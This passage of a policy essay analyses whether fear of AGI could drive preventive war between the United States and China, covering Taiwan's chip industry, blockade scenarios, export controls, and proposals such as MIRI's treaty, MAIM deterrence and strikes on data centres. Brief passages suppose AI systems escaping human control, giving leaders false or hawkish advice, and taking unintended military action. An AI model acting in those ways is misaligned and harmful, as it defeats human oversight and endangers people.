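These losses might not deter a Chinese government afraid of AGI. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, losses from war make little difference until they approach half the value of everything at stake. If Chinese leaders believe that an American AGI would put them permanently at Washington's mercy, a sixth of one year's output is far below that level. Deterrence would then have to come mostly from the risk of nuclear war.

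Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a strong reason to prevent a war over the island but a weaker reason to join one. American forces could not keep the factories running simply by joining the war. The factories need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and fighting around the island would interrupt all of these supplies even if the United States eventually won. The United States might therefore prefer to press Taiwan into concessions.

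Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, accepts that Taiwan's chip industry might lead the United States to defend the island, and objects to the shield for that reason. He fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona could come to look like a bribe for that defense, and argues that protecting chip plants cannot justify a war with a nuclear power. His fear is a little odd, because plants in Arizona should make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. But the plants would still rely on research and engineers in Taiwan, so for some years the investment could increase American interest in the island's safety.

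### Cutting off a rival's compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, treats Taiwan's chip industry as a danger. It argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even turn an American lead into a decisive Chinese one, because China has spent heavily on its own chip industry while the West relies on Taiwan's.

China might be able to disrupt Taiwan's chip production with a blockade alone. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so its chip plants could run short of power without being attacked. China could present the blockade as a customs inspection, tighten or loosen it at will, and offer to let chips through to countries that stayed out of the dispute. An American president might hesitate to retaliate over ships turned back from Taiwan, even one who would respond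 at once to a missile strike on an American city.

How much losing Taiwan's chips would slow the United States depends on how much time passes, because the chips it already has would keep working. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units of AI compute and China with 10, in proportion to the shares Epoch AI found. If trade continues, both double their compute every year. If China cuts off Taiwan, the United States can add only 7 units a year from other sources. China also loses its supply of imported and smuggled Taiwanese chips, and its own factories add 4 units in the first year and twice as many in each later year.

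| Years after the cutoff | United States, trade continues | China, trade continues | United States, Taiwan cut off | China, Taiwan cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 72 | 10 |
| 1 | 144 | 20 | 79 | 14 |
| 2 | 288 | 40 | 86 | 22 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 160 | 100 | 70 |
| 5 | 2,304 | 320 | 107 | 134 |

After one year, the United States has 45 percent less compute than it would have had with open trade. It has only as much as it would otherwise have reached in under two months, a delay of about ten months, compared with four months in the earlier example of an attack on four training sites. But the United States still has more than five times as much compute as China, and China does not overtake it until the fifth year.

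The blockade in this example would gain China time, but it would be a poor way to win a race that ended within a year or two. A Chinese government that expected AGI in 2027 would have to hope that the delay was long enough for it to steal the technology or negotiate. A government that expected a slower race would have more to gain, provided that American and allied factories did not expand in the meantime. Over five years they probably would expand, but they would start from a weak position. In 2025, wafers for Nvidia's most advanced chips still had to be shipped from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

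China would gain less from capturing Taiwan's chip factories than from halting their production. The factories depend on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could disable its machines remotely. An invasion would very probably fail to give China a working TSMC.

### How export controls change what China would lose

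In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argued that trade restrains a government only as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects a rival to cut off something vital, its dependence gives it a reason to fight. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil supply, and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies early the next year.

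American chip controls first targeted individual companies. In October 2022 they widened to cover the computing equipment behind advanced AI, and further rules followed in 2023 and 2024. In November 2024, on American orders, TSMC stopped making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Each restriction leaves China with less to lose by attacking Taiwan, because a war can't cut off chips that China already can't buy. It also gives Chinese leaders more reason to think that the United States means to keep China behind permanently.

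But even with the export controls, China would still lose some of its chip supply if a war stopped production in Taiwan. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that Chinese developers adapted by using more efficient models and chips designed to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these chips, Nvidia's H800, which TSMC made. Most smuggled chips are also made in Taiwan, and the controls don't restrict most chips for phones, cars and household goods.

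The comparison with Japan is also imperfect because Japan could burn the oil it captured, whereas China could not easily run TSMC's plants. Controls on AI chips therefore give China little reason to seize the factories. They give it more reason to stop the factories from supplying Americans, since China has less to lose when its own access to the chips is restricted. Selling China more Taiwanese chips would give it more to lose but would also help it catch up in AI, and American governments have disagreed about which matters more.

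### The proposal to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed deterring a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by threatening to destroy the island's chip industry. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought, so threats of war were becoming less effective. They argued that Taiwan and the United States should instead convince Beijing that a conquered Taiwan would be a burden.

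"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" (2021) proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion mainly by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. The paper called TSMC China's most important supplier and noted that China's own factories made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. It argued that without TSMC, China's high-tech industry would stop in the middle of a war and suffer for years afterwards. Because Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would wreck its own best company, the paper suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, and plans to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants in China. The paper cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War.

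McKinney and Harris combined this threat with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find waiting tolerable. They admitted that no single threat would be enough, and that their plan meant accepting that China could take the island.

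*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest, argues in reply that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan would need advanced chips for its own missiles. It prefers a chip embargo, which could frighten Beijing without destroying the factories.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants too. In October 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that there was no need to do so, because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. The following May, after an American congressman had mentioned blowing up the plants, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate it. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had similarly told CNN that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. If Chen and Liu are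 right, China would lose the chips anyway, so an explicit threat to destroy the plants would add little deterrence and would cause resentment in Taiwan.

AGI creates a more basic problem for the proposal, because McKinney and Harris assumed that China wanted the factories or at least needed their output. If China invaded to slow American AI, destroying TSMC would serve that purpose. The threat might still deter an invasion with other motives, but export controls have weakened it because China now gets fewer of the best chips from Taiwan than it did in 2021.

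### Do chips figure in China's motives?

The People's Republic of China has wanted Taiwan since 1949, decades before the chipmaker TSMC was founded in 1987, and it shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law allows force in three cases, none of which concerns chips: if Taiwan secedes, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. In a 2022 white paper, the government based its case for unification mainly on history, sovereignty and national rejuvenation, and blamed Taiwan's ruling party and foreign interference for the tension.

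Drawing on Chinese military writing and at least one Chinese analyst, McKinney and Harris attributed Beijing's growing assertiveness to its improved odds of winning and its fear that Taiwan was drifting away. They mentioned the chip industry as something China might lose.

A prominent exception is Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-backed think tank in Beijing, who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West sanctioned China as it had Russia. Chen also complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States, and wanted to stop the move from succeeding. Nothing shows that this one economist's speech reflected a plan. Still, official documents would be unlikely to state such a motive, and most of those available predate the rapid AI progress of 2026.

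Chips are unlikely to be why China wants Taiwan, but they could affect when it acts. China might move sooner if it thought a blockade would delay an American AGI. This added risk would be hard to measure, because the same crisis could have begun for another reason, such as a Taiwanese election.

### What happens as production moves abroad

The Trump administration wants the United States to make 40 percent of the advanced chips it needs by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity there impossible, and it promised in July to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The market research firm IDC expects American contract chipmaking capacity to grow by 8.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and Taiwan's by 2.8 percent, as SemiMedia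 reports. Over four years, that is about 38 percent growth in the United States and 12 percent in Taiwan, which starts from a much larger base. An earlier forecast gives reason for caution about a quick change. In 2023 one researcher expected Taiwan's share of 7-nanometre and newer chips to fall from 80 to 66 percent by 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Yet DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) still puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips, a narrower category, at more than 90 percent.

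Many Taiwanese worry that Americans will care less about defending them once the chips are made in Arizona. The Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move production has reduced trust in the United States and raised doubts about whether the chip industry protects Taiwan. But moving production would also make a blockade less useful to China as a way of slowing American AI. If the United States could get half its chips elsewhere, it would lose perhaps half as much compute in a blockade, while China would face much the same sanctions and risk of war.

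The risk of war also depends on which country reduces its dependence on Taiwan first. If China learns to make enough good chips before the United States does, there will be a period when an attack would do relatively little damage to China and a great deal to the United States. If American factories grow first, Chinese leaders may think they are losing their chance to slow the United States, which is the usual reasoning behind a preventive attack. Chen Wenling's complaint about TSMC's move to America already resembles this reasoning.

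Taiwan may be safer investing in weapons than relying on other countries' need for its chips. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that the island's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Feith also warned against spending too little on asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons, such as mobile missiles and sea mines, that a small country can use against a large invader.

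## Proposals to use or threaten force against AI projects

If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it could give other reasons for doing so. Some American writers, however, have openly argued since 2023 for using force against AI projects, or at least for planning to. Their proposals have different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on superintelligence, with force as the last resort against anyone who breaks it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes that rivals deter each other from bids for dominance. Jacob Stokes wants the United States to work out how it might stop China from building AGI, while American companies keep trying to build it.

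| | Enforcing a ban | Deterring a bid for dominance | Striking a rival alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody builds superintelligence | Nobody gets far ahead | The attacker stays ahead |
| Who decides | Members of a treaty | Each rival for itself | One government |
| Evidence | A breach of published limits | Signs that a rival is pulling away | A forecast that the rival will reach AGI first |
| How the target can avoid attack | Obey the limits | Slow down or share control | Let the attacker win the race |

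The factor in the last row strongly affects whether a threat can work. A government is more likely to give in to a threat if it expects to be safe afterwards. A state that gave up AGI while its rival carried on would have no such assurance, because it would soon face a more powerful rival.

### Enforcing a ban

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that this was far too little. He thinks nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that would let people survive, so building one with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. A ban would therefore have to cover every country, including those that refused to sign it, and governments would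 need some way to stop a country that ignored it.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large training clusters, track every advanced chip and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant conventional strikes, although some readers thought he was calling for nuclear ones. He accepted that the strikes might start a nuclear war, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of one to prevent large training runs. In an addendum, he argued that every effective law or treaty ultimately depends on force, and that its supporters should admit this.

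Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if a country outside the treaty starts building a dangerous data centre, the treaty's members should first explain that they fear for their lives and offer the country membership on equal terms. If it refuses, they say the members should destroy the data centre by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional bombing, even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation.

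The conclusion could hold even for someone much less certain of extinction than they are. Suppose an air strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a quarter of humanity. The expected loss is 1.25 percent of humanity, so a strike that permanently removed the danger would save more lives than it took, on average, if the project had more than a 1.25 percent chance of killing everyone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent.

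But a strike might only delay the danger, because someone else could build the same thing later. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the project would need more than a 12.5 percent chance of killing everyone to justify the strike, and the median respondent's estimate would no longer be high enough. This is the best argument for using force to enforce a ban that nearly everyone has joined, since bombing one project while ten others continue would add very little safety for the same risk of war.

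*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by MIRI researchers, sets out such a ban, with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, restrict research that could get round the limit, and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a 16-chip cluster would take about five years to reach the training limit. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis would take about half an hour. Members could not tell from satellite photographs whether a site that large was obeying the rules, so the draft relies on inspectors to track chips and check how they are used.

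If someone breaks the rules, the draft allows "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council normally come first, and members may not use a breach as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. But a single member can act on evidence it considers credible, and the treaty's council reviews the action afterwards. This is a weak safeguard because a government can find evidence credible and be wrong, as the American government was about Iraq in March 2003. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence, which most lawyers would not extend to bombing a country for training a model.

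Miles Brundage distinguishes between enforcing known standards and attacking without them. If a limit is public, a government can stay below it and prove it to inspectors, and other governments can judge whether an attacker had grounds to strike. When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq had accepted international inspections and the inspectors had reported no breach, so Israel was acting on its own forecast of what Iraq would do. A strike under MIRI's treaty could be much better justified, at least if inspectors had found a breach before the attack.

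A coalition that included both the United States and China could probably coerce a small country or a company, and sanctions might usually be enough. It is much harder to see how the coalition could enforce a ban against either the United States or China. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that superintelligence was dangerous and withdrew, an American strike would look to them like an attempt to keep China behind. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that openly explaining the fear of superintelligence would prevent this misunderstanding. It might help if the United States had visibly shut down its own projects, but China could still retaliate. The ban would be safest if both governments believed the argument for it, because neither would then have much reason to break it. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

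### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to fear for its survival if a rival is about to gain sole control of superintelligence, and to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter the rival from trying, without a treaty or any agreement that AI could kill everyone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

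Delaney, writing for IAPS, breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 percent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

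Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described. The same numbers give about a 17 percent chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down. Not every such case would end in war, but a policy meant to prevent disaster looks less attractive if it fails in two out of five cases where China carries out the threat. The multiplication also treats the premises as largely independent, but as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response, so the second probability depends partly on the third.

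Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about world domination, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. But hawks in Washington might treat restraint as surrender, and China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. China could hardly demand that the United States stop while its own companies sped up, so the threat would be most believable if Beijing were also willing to stop. The two countries would then need something close to a treaty, with inspections to show that neither was secretly trying to pull ahead.

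*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. One of its objections is that nobody knows which development should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is an obvious event, but a leading state could automate its AI research in small steps, and its rival would have to accept each one or attack over something that looked minor.

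They also worry that MAIM would make states quick to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a state with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, can wait to confirm that a warning is real. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act, so it would have reason to attack on early and doubtful evidence. The leading state would have reason to hide its work or to strike first at the forces that threatened it.

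In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say the main thing to deter is AI research that runs without people, since it could turn a small lead into a very large one. They also think the alternatives are worse, because an unrestrained race is dangerous and a treaty needs some means of enforcement. Delaney's article includes, without endorsing it, another reply that a vague threat can still deter. For example, NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

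These replies answer the first RAND objection better than the second. A leading state may well be more cautious if it does not know where the line is, but the follower does not know either and might attack over a false alarm. Research automation is also a poor tripwire if it happens gradually. By November 2026 METR thought AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research, and people were still doing some of the most important work. No government is known to have sabotaged an American AI company to slow it down. Perhaps the danger is not yet great enough, or sabotage has stayed secret, but there is little sign so far that fear of attack is restraining anyone.

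A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, welcomed its frankness about missile strikes but complained that it presented things its writers wanted to happen as inevitable, in a way that might make them happen. The complaint has some merit, because the prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. China might be likely to sabotage American AI even if this made everyone less safe. Delaney, who separates the two, lists MIRI researchers among MAIM's critics, so people who accept force to uphold a ban do not necessarily accept it as a way for rivals to manage a race.

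The recommendation also has odd consequences. Delaney points out that someone who wanted MAIM to work should oppose the strongest cybersecurity for American AI companies, so that China could watch them and, if necessary, disable their models without missiles. If the goal were instead for the United States to win the race, it should harden data centres, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation. American companies are unlikely to leave their models exposed for the sake of stability, since thieves and criminals could use the same weaknesses. Frelinger and Mueller prefer to make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack.

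MAIM at least accounts for the risk of nuclear retaliation, since it begins with covert action and leaves missile strikes for later. But covert sabotage may gain too little time, and the later steps lead towards the war that the threat is supposed to prevent. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States. These would destroy electronics across the continent, so the American government would be very unlikely to treat them as a limited attack on its AI industry.

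### Planning to stop China

Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The fifth of its nine recommendations is an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. CNAS's summary does not mention bombing. The paper also recommends diplomatic channels with China and warns against "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

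The full report goes further than the summary. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that a state behind in the race could sabotage the leader's AGI, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He adds that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

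At the online launch on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked out what it meant for policy. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports that he also thought American intelligence had for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it was extremely reckless to propose bombing data centres for what they might do in future.

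Much of the press reported Stokes's proposal to study intervention as a proposal to attack. Collins (2026) attributed that advice to Stokes in the headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) described it to German readers as a proposal for the United States to bomb the sites. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), repeated the claim, although the database warns users not to treat its entries as the OECD's views. Stokes did want the government to consider strikes, but an exercise could also convince participants that strikes would be a terrible idea.

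Chinese commentators had reason to object even to the accurate version. Hu Xijin's article treats Stokes as a member of an influential circle who could easily return to government. Hu proposed retaliating against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against the United States itself, which he suggested hitting with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He thought China could easily afford this at a few hundred million yuan. He did not discuss how Americans would know before the missile landed that its warhead was not nuclear. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu presented all this as a way to prevent war by making an attack unthinkable, an argument similar to the one American supporters of deterrence make.

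Other reactions were milder. Guancha called the proposal reckless but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, took it as a sign that the Americans were getting anxious, according to Kankan News. China's government does not seem to have answered Stokes directly. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about American AI companies, China.com reports, and said that spreading stories about an AI threat was in nobody's interest. The Chinese and American governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety that month, as 愛傳媒 noted, so both had reason to avoid a public argument.

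Planning for an attack does not necessarily make one more likely. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of attacking China's nuclear programme strengthened the case for leaving it alone. An exercise on AGI could be similarly useful if it made officials decide, before a crisis, how good their evidence would have to be. But Stokes words the question as when and how to intervene, and the people running the exercise should also ask whether to intervene at all. Johnson's study was also secret, so Chinese editors could not use it to argue for more warheads.

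A policy of striking to stay ahead would be harder to defend than either of the other proposals. The United States would decide alone, using its own estimate of China's programme, and China could not avoid attack by obeying a rule, because the United States would not be obeying it either. Copies of China's models would probably survive a strike, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Because China is behind in the race, a Chinese official who accepted this reasoning would have more cause to plan strikes than an American one. Hu has already asked Chinese think tanks to publish recommendations in reply.

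## Why states may hold back from preventive attack

Neither Jacob Stokes nor Hu Xijin speaks for a government, and governments have reasons to be more cautious than commentators. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, July 2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND make the case for expecting caution. Preventive war is one of the six paths to war they consider.

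| Path | How AI might lead to war | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| New opportunities | A state gains a large advantage and sees a chance to attack | Nuclear weapons still protect the strongest rivals |
| Preventive war | A state fears a rival's coming advantage | An attack risks nuclear retaliation and might not stop the rival |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs the attacker fewer lives and less money | The victim can still make the war expensive by retaliating |
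| Upheaval at home | Leaders use a foreign war to deflect public anger | Leaders in trouble at home often want calm abroad |
| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Governments usually try to contain a crisis they did not want |
| Bad advice | AI gives leaders false or very hawkish advice | Officials can check the advice and reject it |

The article concludes that none of these paths is likely to trigger a major war directly. RAND's summary of the reasons is that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the risk further. The last column of the table applies these reasons to each path and draws partly on the history of war.

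The case for expecting restraint is strongest for accidental wars. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In the 2026 scare over a Chinese cargo ship, officials caught the AI's mistake after aircraft had taken off but before anyone boarded the ship. Biddle complains that the technology industry has been too busy imagining future catastrophes to pay attention to this incident.

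The case for human oversight is weaker when the danger is bad advice from AI. Mueller thinks major wars usually happen because clever leaders with fairly good information make poor decisions, and he doubts that AI will change this. Oversight would not help much if a leader already wanted to attack and the AI's advice supported it.

The effect of upheaval at home is harder to judge. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China's government has tended to compromise in border disputes when it felt insecure at home. Mass unemployment caused by AI might therefore make Beijing more careful abroad, but no modern government has faced quite that kind of upheaval.

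Crisis procedures offer less protection now than in the later Cold War, because no similar procedures exist yet for AI more capable than people, as Rendall and colleagues point out. The American and Chinese leaders did not tell their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI until May 2026, according to CNAS.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash, whom Clark quotes, say a preventive attack is most likely when a state both expects a large shift in power to leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival and thinks force would be a cost-effective way to forestall its decline. A state that doubts either point has little reason to attack.

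Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units of value from a rival's AGI if the technology is as powerful as people fear, and nothing otherwise. An attack would have a 50 percent chance of preventing that loss, but would itself cause a loss of 40 units on average, including lost trade and the risk of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if the government is more than 80 percent sure that AGI will be that powerful, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40.

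| Case | Loss from the rival's AGI | Chance that an attack prevents it | Cost of attacking | Confidence needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 40 | 80% |
| AGI spreads slowly, so the loss is smaller | 60 | 50% | 40 | Never worthwhile |
| The attack is more reliable | 100 | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| Retaliation is worse | 100 | 50% | 60 | Never worthwhile |

In the baseline case, a government that was 60 percent sure of the danger would still hold back. If AGI spread slowly or retaliation were worse, it would hold back even if it were certain. Real leaders do not calculate this neatly, but the example distinguishes restraints that better evidence could remove, because they depend on doubt, from those that do not depend on doubt.

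### Disbelief and uncertainty

Rendall and colleagues give doubt about superintelligence as one of their main reasons for expecting no preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers, who have no experience of it, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Even if this complacency prevented war, it would be dangerous, because it could also stop policymakers from preparing for an AI that escapes human control.

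This restraint has weakened, at least in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Such slogans may reflect little more than a wish to lead an important industry. But by December 2026, officials who doubted the technology also had to account for METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic and two companies' discovery of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

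Hendrycks and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as their own. They add that military cyber units prepare to disrupt a rival's technology even when little is at stake, because that is their job. It is sensible for anyone defending an American data centre to plan for this, but what analysts think and cyber units prepare for is weaker evidence of what China's leaders would do. Those leaders may not listen to their analysts, and they would have to approve anything as serious as an attack.

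A government that takes AGI seriously may still be unsure who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time and that commercial pressure will keep breakthroughs fairly public. They think that a state with a temporary lead would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to take dramatic action. The assumption that breakthroughs will be public is less safe than it was in 2025, because some companies now withhold their best models.

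Fearon says that uncertainty about hacking could also be a mild force for peace if both sides have similar abilities. If each can break into the other's military networks, neither can be confident that its own complex operations will work. A general planning to destroy a dozen data centres at once wouldn't know whether the enemy had already read the plan or tampered with the missiles. But if only one side could clear intruders out of its own systems while disabling the enemy's, that side might become bolder.

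The worse the possible retaliation, the more certain a leader is likely to want to be before attacking. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 despite uncertainty, but Iraq could not destroy American cities.

### What China wants from AI

China's beliefs matter especially because it is behind in the race. The CNAS report considers four interpretations of China's pursuit of AGI and concludes that its approach is probably a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Stokes thinks AGI might never become the central aim of China's AI community.

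Researchers disagree about which Chinese view of AI matters most. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* similarly finds that they care far more about using AI throughout the economy than about AGI, and cites a Politburo study session whose official message was to keep AI "application-oriented". The policy journal American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese view and compares it to thinking of AI as a new kind of electricity. An official who holds this view would probably see an American breakthrough as something for Chinese factories to adopt.

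Some Chinese researchers expect AGI but think robots and self-driving cars, which learn from the physical world, are a better route to it than ever larger language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is pursuing AGI and practical applications at the same time, and is backing several technical approaches, including AI modelled on the brain. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further, arguing that the government made targets linked to AGI part of the country's modernisation goals in a plan of August 2025.

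China's official statements can support both sides of this argument. A policy text quoted by Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* encourages work on "pathways" towards AGI, but it also lists AI agents, robots and swarms, which is far from a crash programme. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while most Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions, and do talk about AGI. But Chinese companies can't buy enough advanced chips, so their priorities may partly reflect what they are able to attempt.

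On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not yet see the AI race as a matter of national survival, which is a good reason to think they are not planning an attack now. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This evidence is a much weaker guide to what China would do after an American breakthrough, because a government with modest plans for its own AI can still fear another country's. Some Chinese military researchers, for example, already worry about American AI finding China's missiles.

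A late change of mind about AGI could be especially dangerous. Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem to believe strongly in AGI, but warned that the later a country comes to something, the worse the consequences for it.

### The time a new technology takes to spread

A new technology usually changes the balance of power slowly. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply more than half until around 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories before the motors were much use. Mueller assumes that AGI would also take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies, armed forces and governments.

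If he is right, a state that is behind has time to catch up or bargain. It also fears a smaller loss, and in the earlier example a smaller loss is enough to make an attack pointless.

AI may spread faster than electric motors did, partly because AI could do some of the redesigning. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are guesses, and the respondents know more about AI than about factories. But some military benefits, such as better cyber weapons, could arrive well before the economic ones.

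Slow adoption could also mislead the state that is ahead. It might see its advantage shrinking before it had gained much from AGI and decide to attack its rival's programme while its own technology was still better.

### Copying instead of attacking

Mueller suggests that China might follow a "fast follower" strategy. It would let the Americans reach AGI first, copy or steal what they had built, and try to put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then damage the research China wanted to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

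Theft has advantages over bombing. In the earlier example, a government certain of AGI's power would expect an attack to save it 50 units at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 10. If stealing the technology cost only 5 and had a 40 percent chance of preventing the whole loss, the net gain would be 35. Spies caught in a company's network would also cause a much smaller crisis than missiles.

Better security could change that choice. If American companies cut the chance of a successful theft to 10 percent, the net gain from stealing would fall to 5, and an attack would look better. Companies still have good reasons to protect their models from criminals and hostile states. But if China could neither buy the best chips nor steal the best models, it would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

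The strategy also depends on following fast enough. China has far less compute than the United States, so even if it stole an AGI, it might run far fewer copies than the United States could. If the American AI were improving itself quickly, the stolen version could be out of date before China had it working.

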